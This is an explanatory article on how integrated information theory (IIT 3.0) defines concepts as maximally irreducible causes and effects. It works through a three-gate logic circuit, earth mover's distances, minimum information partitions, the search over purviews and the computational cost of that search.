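# Concepts in integrated information theory: maximally irreducible causes and effects

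## What does integrated information theory mean by a concept?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a mathematical theory of consciousness that describes systems of elements, such as neurons or logic gates. A concept in IIT is one or more of these elements in their current state, together with the one cause and the one effect that they specify most irreducibly within the system. They specify a cause by making some past states of the system more probable than others, and an effect by doing the same for future states. The cause or effect is irreducible if every way of cutting the elements and their connections into separate pieces would destroy some of this constraint on the system's states. The concept's φ (small phi) is the amount that the least damaging cut destroys.

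Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, has developed IIT with colleagues since the early 2000s. The definition above belongs to the third version, IIT 3.0, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi set out in full in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). They wanted a procedure that would determine, for any physical system in a given state, whether it is conscious, how conscious it is, and what it is conscious of. They used concepts to answer the last question. In their view, an experience consists of the concepts of a conscious system, and each concept contributes one part of the experience's quality.

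### From experience to mechanisms

Neuroscientists who study consciousness usually start with the brain and ask which activity accompanies experience. IIT starts with experience instead. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) argues that deriving mind from matter may be nearly impossible, but that one can list the essential properties of experience and ask what kind of physical mechanism could account for them. These properties are IIT's axioms, which its proponents regard as beyond doubt. The corresponding requirements for physical systems are its postulates.

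IIT 3.0 has five axioms about experience and five corresponding postulates about physical mechanisms, where a mechanism is anything with a causal role in a system. The existence axiom is that experience undeniably exists, and the postulate is that mechanisms in a state exist too. The composition axiom is that an experience has many aspects in combination, such as a red triangle on the left and a blue square on the right, and the postulate is that elementary mechanisms can combine into higher-order ones. The information axiom is that each experience differs in its own way from all other possible experiences, so a mechanism counts only if its state constrains the possible past and future states of the system. The integration axiom is that an experience is irreducible to its parts, as when seeing the word SONO on a page is more than seeing SO on one half-page and NO on another, so whatever a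 mechanism specifies must be irreducible to what its parts specify separately. The exclusion axiom is that an experience has definite borders and a definite grain, with no fuller or thinner experience superimposed on it, so a mechanism has at most one cause and one effect, the most irreducible ones.

The last three postulates apply first to single mechanisms and then to whole systems. A concept is what satisfies them at the level of a single mechanism.

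No postulate is deduced from its axiom. Oizumi and colleagues call the postulates unproven assumptions. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), which presents the next major version, still lists the possibility that the axioms, or their translation into postulates, may not be sound or unique among the ways the theory could be wrong. One can understand the definition of a concept and calculate with it without accepting the axioms or postulates, but the link to consciousness depends on them.

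### Three logic gates

Oizumi and colleagues illustrate their definitions on a system of three elements, small enough to check by hand. An element is a basic unit that can be in one of several states, here on (1) or off (0). A is an OR gate, which is on if B, C or both were on one time step earlier. B is an AND gate, which is on if A and C were both on. C is an XOR gate, which is on if exactly one of A and B was on. All three update at the same time. A state of the system is a string of three digits in the order A, B, C, and the state under study is 100, with A on and the other two off.

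In the original example, these gates are part of a larger network that also includes elements D, E and F. The candidate set is the set of elements under analysis, here ABC. The analyst holds everything outside it fixed at its actual values (D off, E on, F off) as background conditions. Only causes and effects within the candidate set count toward a concept.

The transition probability matrix (TPM) gives the probability of each possible next state of the candidate set, given its current state. For ABC, it has eight rows, one per current state, and eight columns, one per next state.

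| Current state | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

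In the row for 100, B and C are both off, so A turns off. C is off, so B stays off. Exactly one of A and B is on, so C turns on, and the next state is 001. The column for 100 shows its possible past states, which are 110 and 001. Every entry is 0 or 1 because these gates are deterministic. The method also allows noisy elements, which would give fractions.

Left alone in state 100, the system alternates between 100 and 001, so an observer would see only two of its eight states. It can never enter 010 or 011 on its own, because B comes on only if C was on, and then A comes on too. Those two states therefore have empty columns in the TPM. They still have rows, as every state does, because the analyst builds the TPM by forcing the elements into each possible state and recording what follows. IIT defines causes and effects by what would happen under such interventions, so the six states that the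 system never visits from 100 matter to its concepts as much as the two it does visit.

A mechanism is one element or a group of elements, in its current state, considered as a single causal unit. ABC contains seven candidate mechanisms: A, B and C singly, the pairs AB, AC and BC, and the whole trio. When A alone is the mechanism, the only given is that A is on. Although B and C belong to the candidate set, they are treated as independent noise, each equally likely to be on or off.

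A purview is the set of elements over which one calculates a mechanism's causes or effects, and the choice of purview changes the result. For example, when A is on, one can ask what its state implies about the past.

- Over the purview ABC, A's being on rules out 000 and 100, the two states in which B and C were both off, and leaves the other six with probability 1/6 each.
- Over BC, it rules out one state in four and leaves the rest at 1/3 each.
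- Over B alone, it raises the probability that B was on from 1/2 to 2/3.
- Over A alone, it changes nothing, since A has no input from itself.

Each of these probability distributions is a cause repertoire. Effect repertoires work the same way, but for the next state instead of the previous one. If A is on and C's state is unknown, B has a probability of 1/2 of being on at the next step, compared with 1/4 if A's state is also unknown. A is connected to C too, but A's state alone doesn't change the probability that C comes on. That probability is 1/2 whether or not A's state is known, because an XOR gate with one random input is equally likely to be on or off.

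Each purview therefore gives A a different candidate cause or effect. The cause repertoire with the highest φ, the measure of irreducibility, is the mechanism's core cause, and the effect repertoire with the highest φ is its core effect. Together they form its maximally irreducible cause-effect repertoire, or MICE. The mechanism's own φ is the smaller of these two φ values, so an element that receives signals from the rest of the set but sends none back has no concept, even if an outside observer could learn a lot from its state. Oizumi and colleagues find that in state 100 every mechanism of ABC has a concept except the pair AC.

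### A causal role, which need not be a thought

In the three-gate circuit ABC, the concept specified by A in its present state is a causal role. With BC as the purview for the past and B as the purview for the future, A's state implies that at least one of B and C was on, and that B is now more likely to come on than it would otherwise be. This differs from the ordinary sense of a concept as something like a category, the meaning of a word, or a component of thought. The concept of a chair, for example, lets someone recognise chairs and reason about them. A's causal role doesn't sort anything into kinds, and it exists without anyone having to understand it.

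The everyday and IIT senses of "concept" differ in other ways too. People keep their concept of a chair while they sleep or think about lunch, but an IIT concept belongs to a mechanism in a particular state, so ABC has to be analysed again for state 101. An element doesn't have to be on to have a concept. B and C are both off in state 100 and both have concepts, because an AND gate that is off still provides evidence about its inputs and affects what happens next.

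The vocabulary can be confusing, and Oizumi and colleagues add to the confusion. When they defend the rule that a mechanism has only one cause, they remark that concepts such as "chair" and "apple" seem to leave out the accidental details of particular chairs and apples, and they suggest that the neurons underlying such concepts would have similarly restricted causes and effects. This is a conjecture about how a brain might realise some ordinary concepts. It gives no reason to think that every mechanism with a φ above zero stands for a category, and ABC is a clear counterexample. Whether an IIT concept is about anything, and if so what, is a separate question.

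The answer to a question can depend on which sense of "concept" is meant. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* (2015) considers its title question under IIT and two other theories of consciousness. The question is substantive for ordinary concepts, but for concepts in the technical sense, IIT's answer follows from its central claim that an experience is identical to a structure of concepts.

The 2014 paper is inconsistent even in its technical use of "concept". In its summary table, a concept is a mechanism that specifies a MICE, but in the passage that introduces the notion, the concept is the MICE itself. The glossary combines the two, defining a concept as a set of elements together with the MICE it specifies and the associated φ. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it can affect how many concepts there are. Two gates of the same kind, in the same state, with the same inputs and with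 targets that treat them alike, would specify the same causes and effects. They would be two concepts if a concept is a mechanism, but arguably only one if it is a repertoire. They are two under the glossary's definition, and IIT 4.0 defines the successor notion in much the same way, as a mechanism together with its cause and effect. From here on, "concept" means a mechanism with its MICE and a φ above zero.

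The glossary is slightly inconsistent about where concepts can occur. It describes a concept as a mechanism's role within a complex, the only kind of system that IIT counts as conscious, but it also refers to the concepts of any candidate set. The wider use is the workable one, because in IIT 3.0 one needs a set's concepts to determine whether it is a complex. A system can therefore have concepts without being conscious.

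### How the term changed

The term "concept" already had a technical meaning in 2009, in the version of the theory that Oizumi and colleagues later labelled IIT 2.0. Its building blocks were connections, whereas those of IIT 3.0 are elements. Given the system's current state, any set of connections makes some past states more probable than others, and adding connections changes those probabilities. Such a change was an "informational relationship", and a concept was an informational relationship that was entangled, meaning that it did not break down into independent contributions from its parts.

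The simplest case is a two-input AND gate that is currently off. If we consider only the first connection and replace the second input with noise, the first input was probably off, with probability 2/3. The same holds for the second. Multiplying the two distributions gives a probability of 4/9 that both inputs were off, 2/9 for each mixed case, and 1/9 that both were on. But the two connections taken together rule out the last case and give the other three a probability of 1/3 each. The relative entropy between the two joint distributions, a standard measure of how much one differs from another, is about 0.25 bits. "Not both" is therefore a concept in its own right, because combining "probably not the first" and "probably not the second" does not produce it.

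Much of the later definition already appears here, especially the comparison of a whole with the parts that come closest to accounting for it. But only causes counted, so a mechanism did not need to have effects, and no single purview was selected from the candidates. The examples were also closer to everyday speech. An element that fired when neighbouring sensors formed a short bar had the concept "bar", and a drinker who learned to tell red wine from white was acquiring new concepts.

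Tononi published an updated account in 2012, which Albantakis and colleagues group with the 2014 paper as IIT 3.0. By 2014 the definition had the form given above. It used elements instead of connections, included effects as well as causes, and took a maximum over purviews.

The term "concept" lasted only a few more years. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) called maximally irreducible cause-effects "distinctions" instead. They simulated a row of eight units, all off, as a toy model of the brain areas that might underlie the experience of empty space, and found that 133 of its 255 candidate mechanisms qualified. The new word suited this work better, since it would have been odd to call these 133 "concepts" when they were meant to help explain an experience of empty space.

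IIT 4.0 officially replaced "concept" with "distinction" because, Albantakis and colleagues write, the old term "could generate unnecessary misunderstandings". They do not say there which misunderstandings they mean, but the examples of the chair and the apple make them easy to guess. The new word also fits their revised axiom of composition, which says that an experience consists of distinctions (a wall, a bed, one's own body) and the relations that bind them. One term therefore covers both a part of experience and its proposed causal counterpart. This could lead a reader to mistake a single causal distinction for a single thing that someone notices, so Albantakis and colleagues add in a note that a spot or a book that a person can pick out corresponds to a bundle of distinctions and relations.

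IIT 4.0 replaced IIT 3.0's term "concept" with "distinction" and also changed how irreducibility is measured, so the two terms are not quite synonyms.

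## How is the irreducibility of a mechanism measured?

In IIT 3.0, the irreducibility of a mechanism over a given purview is a distance between two probability distributions. One is the repertoire that the mechanism specifies as it stands, and the other is what remains of it after the least damaging cut. The pair BC from the circuit ABC is a convenient case, because the whole calculation runs on small fractions. In state 100 both gates are off, and the question is what this implies about the previous states of A and B. So the mechanism is BC and the past purview is AB. (Why AB and not some other purview is a matter for the search over purviews, which repeats this calculation for each of them.)

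### The cause repertoire of BC

B is an AND gate with inputs from A and C, and it is currently off. If A was off, B had to be off now. If A was on, B would be off now only if C was off. C lies outside the purview, so its past state is treated as equally likely to be on or off. The probability that B would be off now was therefore 1 if A was off and 1/2 if A was on. Oizumi and colleagues assume that all past states are equally probable, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 that A was off. B has no input from itself, so the probability that B was off in the past stays at 1/2.

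C is an XOR gate with inputs from A and B, so it turns off exactly when A and B are in the same state. If C is off, the past state of the purview AB was either 00 (both off) or 11 (both on), each with probability 1/2.

To combine the two gates, one multiplies their repertoires state by state and rescales the result so that it sums to 1.

| Past state of AB | From B alone | From C alone | Product | Rescaled |
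|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

The TPM confirms these probabilities. Three states of ABC (000, 001 and 110) lead to a next state in which B and C are both off. A and B are both off in two of these and both on in the third, which again gives 2/3 and 1/3. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) report the same repertoire in *PyPhi*, which describes their software package for IIT's calculations.

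In general, for a mechanism M with elements m₁, m₂ and so on, and a past purview Z, the cause repertoire is

p(Z | M) = (1/K) × p(Z | m₁) × p(Z | m₂) × …

where K is the sum of the products over all states of Z. For effects, the product runs over the elements of the purview, z₁, z₂ and so on:

p(Z | M) = p(z₁ | M) × p(z₂ | M) × …

This one needs no rescaling, because each factor is already a complete distribution for a different element.

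Multiplying is valid only if the elements influence one another only from one time step to the next, not within a step. Then, once we know the whole previous state, learning that B is off tells us nothing more about C, so the two gates provide separate evidence about the past. This assumption holds by construction for logic gates that all update together. Mayner and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a TPM estimated from recordings such as EEG.

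### Why everything else becomes noise

To find an effect repertoire, the analyst intervenes by holding the mechanism in its present state and setting the other elements of the candidate set at random, then records the purview's state one step later. To find a cause repertoire, the analyst sets the purview and everything else at random one step earlier, records how often the mechanism ends up in its present state, and applies Bayes' rule.

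When assessing mechanism A, the analyst treats B and C as random but keeps the background elements D, E and F fixed, even though the actual states of all five are equally well known. B and C are treated differently because they have mechanisms of their own to contribute to. If the analyst held them at off, the next state of ABC would be 001 with certainty, and a prediction that depends on all three gates would be attributed to A alone. Making B and C random isolates A's own contribution.

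The noise also has to be independent for each connection. Suppose A is on and the future purview is AB. The next state of A depends on B and C, and the next state of B copies C as long as A is on. If the same random value of C went to both A and B, "A off, B on" could never occur, since a C that turns B on would also turn A on. That correlation comes from C and would appear whatever A contributed. IIT therefore gives A and B independent random values of C, so "A off, B on" has a probability of 1/8.

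This can change the answer on the cause side too. Take the pair AB in its present state, A on and B off, with the past state of B as the purview. Four states lead to A on and B off (010, 110, 001 and 011), and B was on in three of them, so someone who knew the circuit would give a probability of 3/4 that B was on. The product rule gives 2/3. The 1/12 difference comes from an inference about C, which feeds both gates. If B is off now, C is more likely to have been off, and if C was off, only B could have turned A on. Independent noise prevents this inference. Mayner and colleagues justify the noise as a way to avoid attributing to the mechanism correlations that originate outside it and its purview. That seems a reasonable aim, but it means that a cause repertoire isn't always the best estimate of what happened.

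In *Computing Integrated Information*, Krohn and Ostwald (2016) show that φ can be calculated without the random copies. They get the same φ values for ABC by summing and multiplying parts of the joint distribution of the system's states at two adjacent time steps. They present this as avoiding interventions, which is correct for the algebra. However, their joint distribution assigns equal probability to all past states, including the six that ABC never visits when started from 100, so it still depends on interventions or on the gates' truth tables.

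Lombardi and López (2018), in *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, argue that these interventions determine what the theory means by information. They draw on manipulability accounts of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Shannon's measure, the standard one in communication theory, is an average over a source's states, weighted by their probabilities, whereas IIT's measure concerns one mechanism in one state, regardless of how often that state occurs. Lombardi and López argue that Shannon's formalism is compatible with several interpretations of information, including a causal one, so the contrast is not simply between causation and statistical dependence, as proponents of IIT often describe it.

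### Distances between repertoires

To measure how much a mechanism constrains a purview, IIT 3.0 uses the earth mover's distance (EMD). If probability is earth piled up on the states, the EMD is the least work needed to turn one arrangement of piles into another:

EMD(p, q) = min Σ f(s, s′) × d(s, s′)

Here f(s, s′) is the mass moved from state s to state s′, and the minimum is over all ways of moving mass that turn p into q. The distance d is the Hamming distance, the number of elements whose states differ. Each unit of mass moved from 00 to 10 adds 1 to the total, and each unit moved from 00 to 11 adds 2.

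Oizumi and colleagues chose the earth mover's distance (EMD) because, in their view, it should matter to a system whether two states differ in one element or two. The relative entropy used in IIT 2.0 ignores this, since it compares only the probabilities of each state and would give the same result if one shuffled the states' labels. With the EMD, φ in IIT 3.0 isn't measured in bits. A distance of 1/3 is equivalent to moving a third of the probability mass between states that differ in one element. Whether the EMD was a good choice is disputed.

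Cause information is the earth mover's distance between a cause repertoire and the unconstrained past, the distribution one would have without knowing the mechanism's state. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate it with an AND gate that has three inputs. If the gate is on, all three inputs were on, and the distance from the uniform distribution over eight states is 3/2. If the gate is off, that rules out only one of the eight states, and the distance is 3/14, one seventh as large. If noise replaces the input connections, the gate's state is equally compatible with every past, so its cause information is zero.

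Effect information is the corresponding distance for the future, but its baseline is different. The analyst sets the unconstrained past to a uniform distribution, whereas the unconstrained future is the distribution the gates produce when all their inputs are random. This distribution can be uneven because gates can favor one output. An OR gate with two random inputs is on with probability 3/4, an AND gate with probability 1/4, and an XOR gate with probability 1/2. For ABC, this gives the state 101 a probability of 9/32 and the state 011 a probability of 1/32.

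Lombardi and López describe both baselines as uniform, but only the past baseline is. For example, mechanism A is on, and its only effect is to raise B's probability of coming on from 1/4 to 1/2, so its effect information over ABC is 1/4. A uniform future baseline would also give 1/4, but only by coincidence. All of it would come from the next state of A, which is on with probability 3/4 whatever A's present state, and the measure would miss A's effect on B because a uniform baseline already gives B a probability of 1/2.

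Adding up the elements like this is a shortcut that works for effects. Mayner and colleagues prove that the EMD between two distributions is the sum of the EMDs for the single elements if the elements are independent in both distributions, as they are in effect repertoires. The elements in cause repertoires often aren't independent, so the sum can be wrong. In the repertoire of BC over AB, each of the two elements was off with probability 2/3. This differs from the baseline of 1/2 by 1/6 for each element, which would give a total of 1/3. The true distance from the uniform distribution is 1/2, because A and B were also certain to be in the same state.

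### The least damaging cut

BC therefore has cause information of 1/2 over AB. But B could still be contributing nothing, or B and C could be contributing separately, each about its own part of the purview. To rule out these possibilities, IIT compares the repertoire with those the mechanism would specify if it were split into parts.

A partition divides the elements of the mechanism and the purview into two groups and replaces every connection between the groups with noise. One group contains the part M₁ of the mechanism and the part Z₁ of the purview, and the other contains M₂ and Z₂. After the cut, M₁ constrains only Z₁ and M₂ constrains only Z₂, so the partitioned repertoire is a product. The minimum information partition (MIP) is the partition whose product comes closest to the original, and φ is the distance that remains:

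cause φ(M, Z) = min EMD[ p(Z | M), p(Z₁ | M₁) × p(Z₂ | M₂) ]

The minimum is over all partitions. The formula for effects is the same, with effect repertoires in place of cause repertoires. A group in a partition can contain only mechanism elements or only purview elements. Purview elements grouped with no mechanism elements take their unconstrained distribution, and mechanism elements grouped with no purview elements drop out of the calculation.

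Krohn and Ostwald count 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide a mechanism and purview with n elements in total into two groups. A two-element mechanism and a two-element purview can therefore be divided in seven ways. In the following table, the first two columns list the past elements to which the present gates B and C remain connected, and the next four columns give the resulting probabilities for the past states of AB.

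| B stays with | C stays with | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A and B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A and B | nothing | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A | A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A | B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| B | A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B | B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| nothing | nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

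The original repertoire is 2/3 on 00 and 1/3 on 11. Cutting B away leaves C's repertoire, which is 1/2 on each. Turning the first into the second means moving 1/6 of the mass from 00 to 11, a distance of 2, so the earth mover's distance between them is 1/6 × 2 = 1/3.

The other six cuts separate C from at least one of its two inputs. When one input to an XOR gate is random, the gate's output gives no information about the other input, so each of these cuts removes everything C contributes. At most, B still indicates that A was probably off. The mixed states 10 and 01, which had zero probability before the cut, then have a total probability of 1/2. That probability has to move a distance of 1, and nothing else needs to move, so the distance between the original and cut distributions is 1/2 for each of the six cuts.

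The cut that removes B is therefore the least damaging, and the cause φ of BC over AB is 1/3. PyPhi returns the same partition and value. One can read this value as how much the pair adds to what C, its more informative member, specifies alone. C alone implies that A and B were in the same state, and adding B makes it more likely that this state was off.

The last row of the table is the unconstrained past, so its value is the cause information. Cutting everything is always one of the options, so φ can never exceed the information over the same purview. It can be much smaller, because a single cut that changes nothing brings it to zero, however much the others would change.

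Krohn and Ostwald work through all 31 partitions in each direction for the trio ABC in state 100, with all of ABC as the purview. The cause φ is 1/2. Only the past states 001 and 110 could have led to 100. Cutting A away makes 000 possible too, and moving a third of the probability there gives a distance of 1/2. The effect φ is only 1/4. The trio determines the next state completely, but even a certain effect can have a low φ if something close to it would have happened by default. The least damaging cut disconnects the next state of B from the mechanism. ABC ensures that B will be off, but an AND gate with random inputs is off three times out of four anyway, so the cut makes a difference only in the remaining quarter of cases.

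### Pairs that come apart

If A and B are two gates with separate inputs and separate outputs, the pair AB has φ = 0. Each purview can be divided into a part connected to A and a part connected to B, and separating A and its part from B and its part severs no connections. Mayner and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the connections between a mechanism and a purview fall into two separate blocks, the repertoire is the product of the blocks' repertoires. Their software uses this result to skip the calculations for such purviews.

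Oizumi and colleagues conclude that such a pair of gates does not exist from the system's own perspective. One can accept the calculation without accepting this conclusion. Both gates still have causes and effects, and an observer could still record their joint state, but that record would contain no more information about the system's past or future than two separate records.

Shared inputs can change this. In an example from the 2014 paper, gate A is on if an even number of its inputs were on, and gate B is on if most of its inputs were on. Suppose that both gates read the same four inputs and both are on. Four is the only even number that is a majority of four, so together the gates imply that every input was on, which neither implies alone. If A and B also feed into the same AND gate, the pair has a joint effect as well as a joint cause, and it counts as a mechanism in its own right.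 If their outputs don't converge, the pair isn't a mechanism, because the fact that all inputs were on makes no difference to the system as such. A pair with separate causes and a joint effect isn't a mechanism either, for the corresponding reason.

Shared connections are necessary but not sufficient for a pair to be irreducible, since the pair's state also matters. In the circuit ABC, the pair AC, with A on and C off, is the only candidate mechanism without a concept. It has a cause φ of 1/3 over the past purview AB, by nearly the same arithmetic as for BC, but it has no irreducible effect, as Krohn and Ostwald also find. C's being off already guarantees that the AND gate B will be off, so A's state adds nothing there. A's state also makes no difference to the XOR gate C when B is random, and A has no connection to itself. Cutting A off from any future purview therefore changes nothing,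 and the effect φ of AC is zero for every purview. If C were on, B's next state would copy A's, and the pair would have an irreducible effect on B.

### Why the smaller value counts

A mechanism gets one value of φ, which is the smaller of the two:

φ = min( cause φ, effect φ )

Suppose the future purview of BC is A. A is an OR gate whose inputs, B and C, are both off, so it will certainly be off. Cutting away either B or C raises A's probability of coming on to 1/2, and cutting away both raises it to 3/4. The cut that makes the least difference changes the probability by 1/2, so the effect φ is 1/2. The cause φ is 1/3, so the φ of BC over these two purviews is 1/3, the smaller of the two values.

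Oizumi and colleagues defend the rule with two limiting cases, first for cause and effect information and then for φ. An element that only receives signals has no effects within the system, since nothing there changes when its state does. An element that only sends signals has no causes within the system, because something external controls it and the system's past states make no difference to it. In both cases the minimum is zero, as it is for AC. They call this the "intrinsic information bottleneck principle", meaning that cause information exists for the system only to the extent that effect information does, and vice versa.

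The postulates don't fully determine that φ should be the minimum of the past and future values. The information and integration postulates together require an irreducible constraint on both the past and the future, which supports the claim that φ should be zero if either value is zero. They don't settle what φ should be when both values are above zero. The product and the geometric mean of the two values would also be zero whenever either value is zero. Oizumi and colleagues concede that other measures may fit their examples, and say only that the minimum captures the principle best.

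The bottleneck image gives some support to the minimum in particular, because widening the wide section of a pipe won't increase the flow through a narrow section after it. But the same water passes through both sections of a pipe, while the two sides of a mechanism can concern different elements. For BC, the cause is about the past states of A and B, and the effect is about the next state of A. Since no common quantity passes from one side to the other, it isn't obvious why a surplus on one side should be ignored. The minimum is probably best seen as a cautious convention, under which a mechanism's irreducibility never exceeds that of its weaker side.

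A different rule for combining cause and effect φ wouldn't change which mechanisms have concepts, as long as it also gave zero exactly when either side is zero. BC would still have one and AC still wouldn't. But it could change how concepts rank. Suppose one mechanism has a cause φ of 1/4 and an effect φ of 1, and another has 1/3 on both sides. Taking the minimum ranks the second higher, at 1/3 against 1/4, while multiplying ranks the first higher, at 1/4 against 1/9. According to Oizumi and colleagues, a concept's φ measures how much the concept is present in an experience, so on their account the choice of rule affects which parts of an experience are more prominent.

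## How are the most irreducible cause and effect found?

In IIT 3.0, one finds a mechanism's core cause by calculating its φ over every past purview in the candidate set and keeping the one with the highest value. One finds the core effect through a separate search over future purviews. The φ of 1/3 for the pair BC in the circuit ABC came from two purviews picked in advance, AB for the past and A for the future. BC has a concept with that φ only if no other past purview has a higher φ than AB.

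### A minimum inside a maximum

Let D(M, Z, P) be the earth mover's distance between the repertoire of mechanism M over purview Z and what remains of that repertoire after partition P. The whole calculation is then

cause φ(M) = max over past Z of [ min over P of D(M, Z, P) ]

effect φ(M) = max over future Z of [ min over P of D(M, Z, P) ]

φ(M) = min( cause φ(M), effect φ(M) )

with cause repertoires in the first line and effect repertoires in the second. The inner minimum gives each purview one score, the cost of its least damaging cut. The maximum picks the purview with the best score. One compares the past with the future only after both searches have finished.

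Since the searches are separate, the core cause and the core effect can concern different elements. If IIT required BC to use the same purview in both directions, the best choice would be AB. BC's effect φ over AB is only 1/4, so BC's φ would drop from 1/3 to 1/4.

Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, separated these operations from the particular repertoires and distance that IIT 3.0 uses. IIT 3.0 is one special case of their general algorithm. Another is a quantum version of the theory, which replaces probability distributions with quantum states and the earth mover's distance with a distance suited to those states. One can therefore doubt the earth mover's distance and still accept the search. They also make explicit that a finished concept contains both repertoires, each weighted by the smaller of the two φ values, so the effect of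 BC has a weight of 1/3 even though its own φ is 1/2.

IIT takes the maximum over the purviews of one fixed mechanism, not over mechanisms. Oizumi and colleagues state that exclusion does not apply across the mechanisms within a candidate set, since single elements and groups can play different causal roles. IIT does select among overlapping systems, and only one of the overlapping sets of elements in a network can be a complex. Kleiner and Tull use the same mathematical operation for both selections, first on the purviews of a mechanism and later on the subsystems of a system.

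The circuit ABC has six concepts. PyPhi's *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, a page of the software's documentation that recalculates the examples of the 2014 paper, gives a φ of 1/6 for A and for B, 1/4 for C and for the pair AB, 1/3 for BC, and 1/2 for the trio ABC. If only the mechanism with the highest φ among overlapping mechanisms could have a concept, the trio's would be the only one left, because the trio overlaps with all the others.

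### The search as a procedure

For a candidate set in a given state, the analyst proceeds as follows.

1. Hold the background elements at their actual values and write down the TPM of the candidate set.
2. Choose a mechanism, which can be any non-empty group of elements in the set.
3. Choose a past purview, again any non-empty group, and calculate the mechanism's cause repertoire over it.
4. Cut the mechanism and purview into two groups in every possible way. Measure how far each cut moves the repertoire, and record the smallest distance as the φ for this purview.
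5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other past purview. The one with the highest φ gives the core cause.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with future purviews and effect repertoires to find the core effect.
7. Take the smaller of the two φ values. If it is above zero, the mechanism has a concept.
8. Go back to step 2 with another mechanism, until none are left.

If every past purview scores zero in step 5, the mechanism has no concept, and step 6 is unnecessary. Ties in step 4 are harmless, because only the size of the smallest distance matters. For the cause of the trio ABC, for example, PyPhi finds a different least damaging cut from the one in the 2014 paper, but both give a distance of 1/2. Ties between purviews in steps 5 and 6 are a more serious problem, because the purview is part of the result.

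### All the purviews of BC

With three elements there are seven purviews in each direction. Working through the steps for BC in state 100 gives these values:

| Purview | Cause φ | Effect φ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| AC | 0 | 0 |
| BC | 0 | 0 |
| ABC | 1/6 | 0 |

On the cause side, gate C accounts for all five zeros. Its state gives no information about the past unless the purview includes both of C's inputs, A and B, so detaching C from the mechanism leaves the repertoire over any other past purview unchanged.

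On the effect side, the next state of C depends on A and B, and A is random here because it lies outside the mechanism. C is therefore equally likely to be on or off next, whatever BC does. This means C can be cut from any future purview that includes it without making a difference, which accounts for four of the five zeros. The fifth zero is for purview B. Gate B has no connection to itself, so cutting it from the mechanism doesn't affect B's next state.

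The core cause of BC is therefore its cause repertoire over AB, as Mayner and colleagues also find, and its core effect is its effect repertoire over A. This means that A and B were in the same state, probably off, and that A will now be off. The concept's φ remains 1/3.

### Why a larger purview can score lower

Adding C to the past purview AB halves the cause φ of BC, from 1/3 to 1/6, even though BC constrains the larger purview more. Its repertoire over ABC gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the past states 000, 001 and 110, and its distance from the unconstrained past is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for AB.

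But irreducibility depends on the cut that makes the least difference. In those three states, the past state of C is only loosely tied to the rest. If A and B were both off, C was equally likely to be on or off, and if they were both on, C was off. Detaching the past state of C from the mechanism, with everything else left connected, makes the state 111 possible and gives it half of the probability that 110 had. This moves one sixth of the total probability by one element, so the cut changes the distribution by a distance of 1/6.

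The other 14 cuts all make a larger difference. Removing gate B from the mechanism makes a difference of 1/2. Leaving gate B connected only to the past state of C, and gate C only to the past states of A and B, makes a difference of 1/3. The remaining 12 cuts separate gate C from at least one of its inputs and make a difference of at least 1/2, for the same reason as in the purview AB.

The trio ABC has the same problem on the effect side. Its effect φ over the purview ABC is only 1/4, because detaching the next state of B makes little difference. That cut is no longer available if B is dropped from the purview, leaving only the next states of A and C. The least disruptive cut now makes a difference of 1/2, for example by making it uncertain whether C comes on. The trio's core effect is therefore over AC, with a φ of 1/2, in agreement with PyPhi.

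Smaller purviews aren't always better either. Shrinking BC's past purview from AB to A lowers its cause φ from 1/3 to 0. This rules out some shortcuts for the search, such as starting with single elements and enlarging the purview only while φ keeps rising. For the cause of BC, that search would stop immediately, because φ is zero for each of A, B and C alone, and it would miss the concept.

### What the search costs

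With 2ᵐ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 cuts for a mechanism of m elements and a purview of k, BC needs 45 cuts over the seven past purviews and another 45 over the seven future ones. For all the mechanisms of a candidate set with n elements, the number of cuts in one direction is

(3ⁿ − 1)² / 2 − (2ⁿ − 1)²

The number of cuts to test in one direction, cause or effect, is 289 for three elements, 28,321 for five, and 1,742,286,623 for ten. Each additional element multiplies the number by about nine. A computer that tested a billion cuts per second would take under two seconds for ten elements but about 190 years for twenty.

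Real computers are much slower than that, because they must calculate a distance between two probability distributions for each cut. According to Mayner and colleagues, the time to calculate an earth mover's distance grows as k × 2³ᵏ, where k is the number of elements in the purview. For ten elements, k × 2³ᵏ is about ten billion.

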